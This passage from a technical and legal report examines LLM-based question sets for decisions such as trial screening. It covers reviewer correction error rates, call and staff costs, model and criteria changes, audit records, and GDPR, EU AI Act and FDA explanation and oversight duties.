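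None of these studies tested a question set with quotations and a fixed combiner, so they don't show that such traces fail. But explanations that seemed helpful have repeatedly done little to help people catch errors, so anyone who claims that a trace improves oversight bears the burden of proof.

### Correcting single answers

Supporters' strongest argument is that a reviewer can correct an answer and recalculate the decision. Koh and colleagues simulated this on knee X-rays by replacing the model's predicted concepts with radiologists' labels. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the prediction error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Correct values can therefore improve the final decision, but the simulation supplied only correct values and did not test whether a reviewer could find the wrong concepts unaided.

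Real reviewers also change some correct answers. Suppose 5% of the model's answers are wrong. A reviewer who fixes 60% of these but spoils 2% of the correct ones leaves an error rate of 3.9%:

0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.039

If the reviewer changes 4% of the correct answers to wrong ones, the error rate rises to 5.8%, which is higher than with no review. A hospital can estimate these rates by having each reviewer check some answers that specialists have already agreed are right or wrong. It can reduce harmful changes by requiring a quotation to support every correction and a second opinion on any correction that reverses a decision.

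Because of leakage, correcting an answer can make the final decision worse. If the combiner has learned that 0.2 on the gray-breast question points to a bird with a gray head, changing the value to 0 removes that clue and may lead to the wrong species. Before the hospital lets doctors correct answers in live cases, it should replace the model's answers with human ones on a test sample. If accuracy falls, the hospital can refit the combiner on human answers, then test it again on the model's answers, since the combiner will normally receive those.

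Corrections to individual answers can also help improve the questions. If doctors keep changing the answer on kidney damage from yes to no for patients whose creatinine rose only temporarily, the question probably needs a rule about how long the rise must last. The hospital would have trouble learning this from a list of overturned verdicts, which would not show that the kidney answer was the common cause.

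## Costs, upkeep and legal duties in use

Reviewing answers, refitting the combiner and retesting it take people's time, which usually costs far more than the language model. An example with 10,000 records and 20 questions shows the difference.

### The price of the calls

Providers charge separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. One call costs

input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

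Suppose a record has 10,000 tokens, a question with its definitions has 100, and an answer with its quotation has 50. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) gives list prices from 22 January 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and GPT-4o cost $2.50 and $10. Newer models have since come out, so a hospital should redo the calculation with the prices of the model it plans to use.

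Caching lowers the price of asking each question in a separate call. The provider briefly keeps the processed record and charges less when a later call begins with the same text, so the record has to come before the question in the prompt. The table assumes that cached text costs a tenth of the normal price. Real discounts vary, and some providers charge extra to store the text.

| Method | Calls | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
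|---|---|---|---|
| One direct question | 10,000 | $311 | $258 |
| 20 questions together | 10,000 | $510 | $400 |
| 20 questions separately, record cached | 200,000 | $1,080 | $875 |
| 20 questions separately, no caching | 200,000 | $6,210 | $5,150 |

With caching, asking the questions separately costs $570 more than asking them jointly at Claude's prices, or about six cents per record. That is a small price for reducing the risk of a halo effect. A reasoning model that uses 500 tokens of reasoning per separate answer adds $1,500 to the bill, and caching does not reduce that part.

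Searching for good questions adds a one-time cost. Butler and colleagues recommend stopping after five to ten rounds of refinement. By their count, each round on 500 documents takes 500 calls to answer the questions and one to propose new ones, so ten rounds take 5,010 calls. A single list of questions without refinement takes 501. With ten questions and records of 10,000 tokens, ten rounds would cost about $170 at Claude's prices.

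After that, each new document takes one call, just as a direct question does. Running costs should also be similar, because their system returns only a row of ones and zeros. The cost gap is wider when every answer needs a quotation, as the first two rows of the table show.

### The price of people's time

The hours below are rough assumptions for the same 10,000 records. They are based on fifteen minutes per reading, to allow for long records. The oncologists in the PANCR-AI study needed roughly four minutes to judge one patient for one trial from a short report.

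| Task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and revising 20 questions | Two hours each | 40 |
| Labelling 400 records | Two readers, 15 minutes each | 200 |
| Settling disagreements | Three minutes per record | 20 |
| Reviewing 5% of the decisions | Ten minutes each | 83 |
| Total | | 343 |

At $100 an hour, this comes to about $34,300, many times the price of the calls. Checking every answer would cost even more. If a reviewer spent only ten seconds on each of the 200,000 quotations, the work would take 556 hours.

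Reading all 10,000 records by hand would take 2,500 hours at 15 minutes each, so the question set saves a great deal of time at this scale. The first three tasks take 260 hours regardless of the number of records, so the system starts to save time only after about 1,100 records. A clinic with 300 patients to screen would probably do better to have people read the files.

According to Wu, separating the reading of sources from the decision is also worthwhile when the number of sources varies between cases, when some sources are much more reliable than others, when conclusions must be traceable to their sources, and when a wrong answer is worse than no answer. If the sources are few, similar and undisputed, Wu recommends putting them all in one prompt, because a model that reads each source separately cannot learn from comparing them.

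### A small trained classifier

A hospital that only needs to classify documents may not need a large language model. Valdes Gonzalez trained three small BERT-family models on four public classification tasks and compared them with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted with and without solved examples. The table gives the best macro-F1 score for each approach.

| Task | Training texts | Small trained model | Prompted large model |
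|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 25,000 | 94.8% | 96.5% |
| Sentiment of short phrases | 47,144 | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| News topics | 120,000 | 94.6% | 91.4% |
| Encyclopedia categories | 560,000 | 99.4% | 98.8% |

The small models cost between $5 and $33 per million texts, and the large ones between $192 and $2,702. A patient record is much longer than a film review, so a BERT model would have to read it in about 20 pieces. Even at $33 per million pieces, 10,000 records would cost only about $7.

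These figures leave out the work of labelling. The smallest training set had 25,000 texts, and labelling that many patient records at 15 minutes each would take 6,250 hours. The figures also assume that the server is always busy. The comparison is most relevant to an insurer or a large hospital group that already has labels from years of past decisions.

A small classifier also returns a verdict without a record of the sub-question answers behind it. A hospital could keep that record by training small models on ChatGPT's answers to the sub-questions, as Urrutia and colleagues did. The small models would learn ChatGPT's mistakes too, so people would still need to check a sample of the training answers.

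### When the language model changes

A combiner's weights fit the answers of one model. Suppose one patient in five has kidney damage. The old model answers "yes" for 90% of these patients and for 20% of the others, so 53% of its "yes" answers are right. A new model answers "yes" for 80% and 5%, so 80% of its "yes" answers are right. A combiner that uses only this question and keeps its old weights will still give every "yes" a probability of 53%. If the cut-off is 60%, the hospital will flag nobody, even though the new model's "yes" answers are right often enough to pass it. The opposite change would be more dangerous, because the combiner would report 80% for answers that are right only 53% of the time.

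Wu argues that a fixed answer format lets a developer replace the reader without changing the arithmetic. The kidney example shows that this is true of the rule's form but not its numbers. Wu adds that different readers must share a calibration scale, but a new model may not have the same scale as the old one.

Before switching models, the hospital should therefore run the new one on its labelled records and compare the two models' answers to each question. For 400 records, this costs about $20 if the questions are asked jointly and $43 if they are asked separately with caching. The hospital can then refit the weights and test the decisions on records it did not use for fitting.

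A model's behaviour can change without any decision by the hospital. Valdes Gonzalez warns that a provider's updates can cause this, though the study did not measure how often. The hospital can check for such changes by sending the model the same 50 records every week and counting the answers that differ. Some models normally give a few different answers, so the warning sign is a rise above the usual number.

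Running an open model on the hospital's own computers prevents unannounced changes to the model and keeps patient data in the building. The hospital can also return to an earlier version if an update goes badly. The best model on the lung disease questions, gpt-oss-120b, was open, so choosing an open model need not reduce accuracy.

### When the criteria change

Official texts can change quickly. On 6 January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published its final guidance on software that supports clinical decisions, and on 29 January it reissued the guidance (Faruq and Deoras, 2026, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an FDA presentation). Anyone who had based questions on the first version had to check them again after 23 days.

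A question set makes such updates easier because each question corresponds to a particular part of the text. Suppose a trial narrows its HbA1c range from 6.5–9.5% to 7–9%. With a written rule, the hospital has to change one question. If the trace contains the quoted values, it can also recalculate past answers without calling the model again.

Fitted weights take more work to update, since the old labels follow the old range. Labels can change only for patients with a value in the removed parts of the range, so specialists can review those patients first. The hospital should also keep the old question set, because a patient who contests last year's decision needs to see last year's criteria. Similarly, a court may judge a contract by the law in force when the parties signed it.

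### Records written to fit the questions

People who know the questions can write documents that produce the answers they want. For example, a platform's lawyers might learn that one question is whether the company can change its terms without stating a reason. They could add "for operational reasons" to the clause, and the answer would change to "no" although the consumer is no better protected. Checking the model's quotations would not catch this, because the model would have quoted the clause accurately.

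Decisions based on written criteria are harder to manipulate in this way than predictions are. A doctor who wants to get an ineligible patient into a trial must usually record something false, such as a heart attack that never happened. Predictions depend on signs that merely accompany the outcome, and people can often change those signs without recording anything false. For example, if a follow-up appointment lowers the predicted risk of readmission, staff can book one for every patient and cancel it later.

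Keeping the questions secret would make this harder, but it would also keep patients and consumers from contesting the decision. It seems better to compare some answers with sources the writer does not control, such as laboratory results or pharmacy records. The hospital can also track how often each department's notes produce a "yes". A sudden jump after the questions become known is worth investigating.

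A jump may also have an innocent cause. Doctors who learn that a question covers interpreters may start recording more carefully when a patient needs one. This improves the records, but the weights may still need refitting because "unknown" no longer means what it did in the training data.

### What to store

An auditor must be able to reconstruct a decision months later, when the patient's record has grown and the hospital uses another model. The final list of answers is not enough to do that.

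| Item | What to keep | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Document | The exact text the model received, with its date | Finding out whether a note was missing or cut off |
| Prompts | Full instructions, question wording and order | Checking definitions and defaults |
| Model | Exact version and settings, such as temperature | Linking errors to a particular version |
| Raw answers | Every reply, including failed and repeated calls | Checking how words became numbers |
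| Passages | Each quotation and its position | Reading it in context |
| Combiner | Weights or rules, default values and cut-off | Recalculating the result |
| Human changes | Old and new answer, person, time and reason | Separating the model's errors from the reviewer's |

Wu proposes a shorter record for each reading of a source, containing the finding, its reliability, the reason for it and its origin. Wu bases the reliability on visible features, such as whether the source is long enough to be informative, because models estimate their own confidence poorly. This format is useful for a single answer, but it omits the settings and later changes needed to reconstruct the whole decision.

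The raw answers are the most important part of the trace to keep, because the hospital may be unable to get them again. A provider can withdraw the model, and the same model may answer differently on a second run. Anyone with the stored answers and weights can still repeat the arithmetic. The trace for the 10,000 records probably takes up less than a gigabyte. Privacy is a larger concern than storage, because the trace copies sensitive parts of each record and needs the same protection as the record itself.

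### The EU right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people in the EU from decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, unless an exception applies (Article 22(1)). It also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions (Article 15(1)(h)).

A decision may still fall under Article 22 even if a person signs off on the result. The law firm Arthur Cox, in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, describes a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding on a contract. A hospital whose nurses almost always follow the combiner might be in a similar position, but this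 is an inference from a credit ruling that no court or regulator has confirmed for trial screening.

In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), case C-203/22, the CJEU explained what people can demand to know about automated decisions. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract for €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, and handing over an algorithm is not enough. It may also be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

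A trace contains much of what such an explanation needs. The hospital could tell the diabetes patient that it counted her as having a major complication mainly because of a kidney finding in a particular note, and that without this finding her probability would have been 40%, below the 50% cut-off. Someone still has to write this in plain language, because a table of 20 weights may be little better than the bare algorithm the court rejected.

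No court or regulator has settled whether such an explanation is sufficient for a question set. The hospital could argue that the quotation and the weight show how it used the patient's data. The patient could reply that nobody has explained how the language model got from the quotation to "yes". The hospital's argument is weakest if the combiner relies mostly on the answer to the direct question, because the principle the hospital "actually applied" is then the model's unexplained answer.

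The trace also cannot prove that the kidney answer is right or that the hospital may lawfully use the criterion. If an insurer asks about a driver's nationality, a perfect trace makes the unlawful question easier to find but does not make it lawful.

A company that sells question sets cannot use trade secrecy to refuse every request for access. It must give the information it considers secret to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law may not automatically bar access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

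### The EU AI Act

The AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output, and to supply instructions that cover accuracy and limitations. Article 14 requires the systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding their output. It also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion.

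A trace can help with both duties because it lets people see and correct individual answers. The accuracy figures for Article 13 still have to come from tests like those for single questions and whole decisions. A button for changing answers does not prove that the oversight works, since reviewers may miss the errors.

Neither duty applies yet. A set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and postponed most rules for high-risk systems. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* gives the new dates, which depend on why a system counts as high-risk.

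| Rule | Systems | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 14 | High-risk because of product safety law (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | Annex III uses, with one exception | 2 August 2026 in the original Act; current effect unclear |

Annex III includes certain systems that help judges interpret facts and law. It does not obviously cover a consumer lawyer's tool for finding unfair clauses. Medical devices fall under Annex I, and Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that they remain subject to the high-risk rules after the Omnibus.

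Article 86 gives people affected by a decision the right to a clear and meaningful explanation if an organisation based the decision on the output of an Annex III system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated. It seems not to help a patient if the hospital's software is high-risk only as a medical device, because it covers only Annex III systems.

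It is unclear whether people can already use this right. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*, a copy of the provision from before the Omnibus, gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date. The postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the right may have taken effect on schedule. But the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in the postponed part, so arguably no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027 and Article 86 has nothing to apply to before then. Both readings are inferences that no court or regulator has confirmed.

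For such an explanation, the trace can supply the main answers and their effect on the result, but not what the human decision-maker did with that result. If a judge read the system's output and then decided on other grounds, she has to provide her own reasons, because they are the main elements of the decision.

The Act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release. The Omnibus requires the Commission to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database. Logs of changed answers and human corrections would fit well in such a plan.

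### Independent review in the United States

In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts medical software from regulation as a device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions with recommendations. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

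*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the FDA interprets these conditions. The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the fourth condition in other ways. The table compares what a trace contains with the guidance's recommendations for that condition, as transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

| FDA recommendation | Does a trace supply it? |
|---|---|
| State the intended use, users and patients | No |
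| Identify the required inputs and their quality | Partly: it lists the documents but sets no standard for them |
| Describe the method, the data behind it and the validation results | No, except for the weights or rules |
| Show relevant facts about the patient, including missing data | Yes, if "unknown" remains visible |

The FDA also says that professionals benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to a patient, for example by matching her data to the criteria in a guideline. A question set shows this well. But the agency warns against information overload and wants the most relevant facts first, so a page that gives 20 answers equal prominence may not be suitable. Some developers, it adds, may need to test with users whether their design allows independent review.

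A quotation and a visible answer may be enough to satisfy the fourth condition even when the language model's reading remains unexplained, but this is an inference that neither the FDA nor a court has confirmed. The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), criticises the guidance for not addressing AI. The guidance does mention AI and machine learning as methods a developer might describe, but that does not resolve this question.

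Even a perfect trace does not help a doctor who has no time to read it. In the FDA's view, software for time-critical decisions fails the fourth condition, because automation bias grows when people cannot weigh other information. Covington points out that the agency still has not defined which decisions are time-critical.

The FDA's examples give some idea of which software it regulates as a device. Faruq and Deoras list software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant among the functions the agency does not intend to regulate, as long as a professional reviews the output. Software that predicts heart failure hospitalisation from data such as daily heart rate and blood pressure remains a device, because the agency considers the decision time-critical. The readmission model of Feng and colleagues also concerns heart failure, but uses discharge notes, laboratory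 values and nursing measurements. It could plausibly be placed in either category, and the readability of its questions would not be enough to determine which.

The FDA says software that gives one specific diagnosis instead of options fails the third condition for the exemption. However, it does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software that gives recommendations directly to patients does not qualify for the exemption, even if its trace is clear.

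The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to explain to applicants why they refused credit. Butler and colleagues say their questions could support these explanations, since an applicant can check whether her debt burden is above 40. But an accurate explanation does not make a refusal lawful. The researchers also say that establishing legal validity would take separate checks for fairness and for questions that stand in for a protected trait, as well as review by experts in the field.
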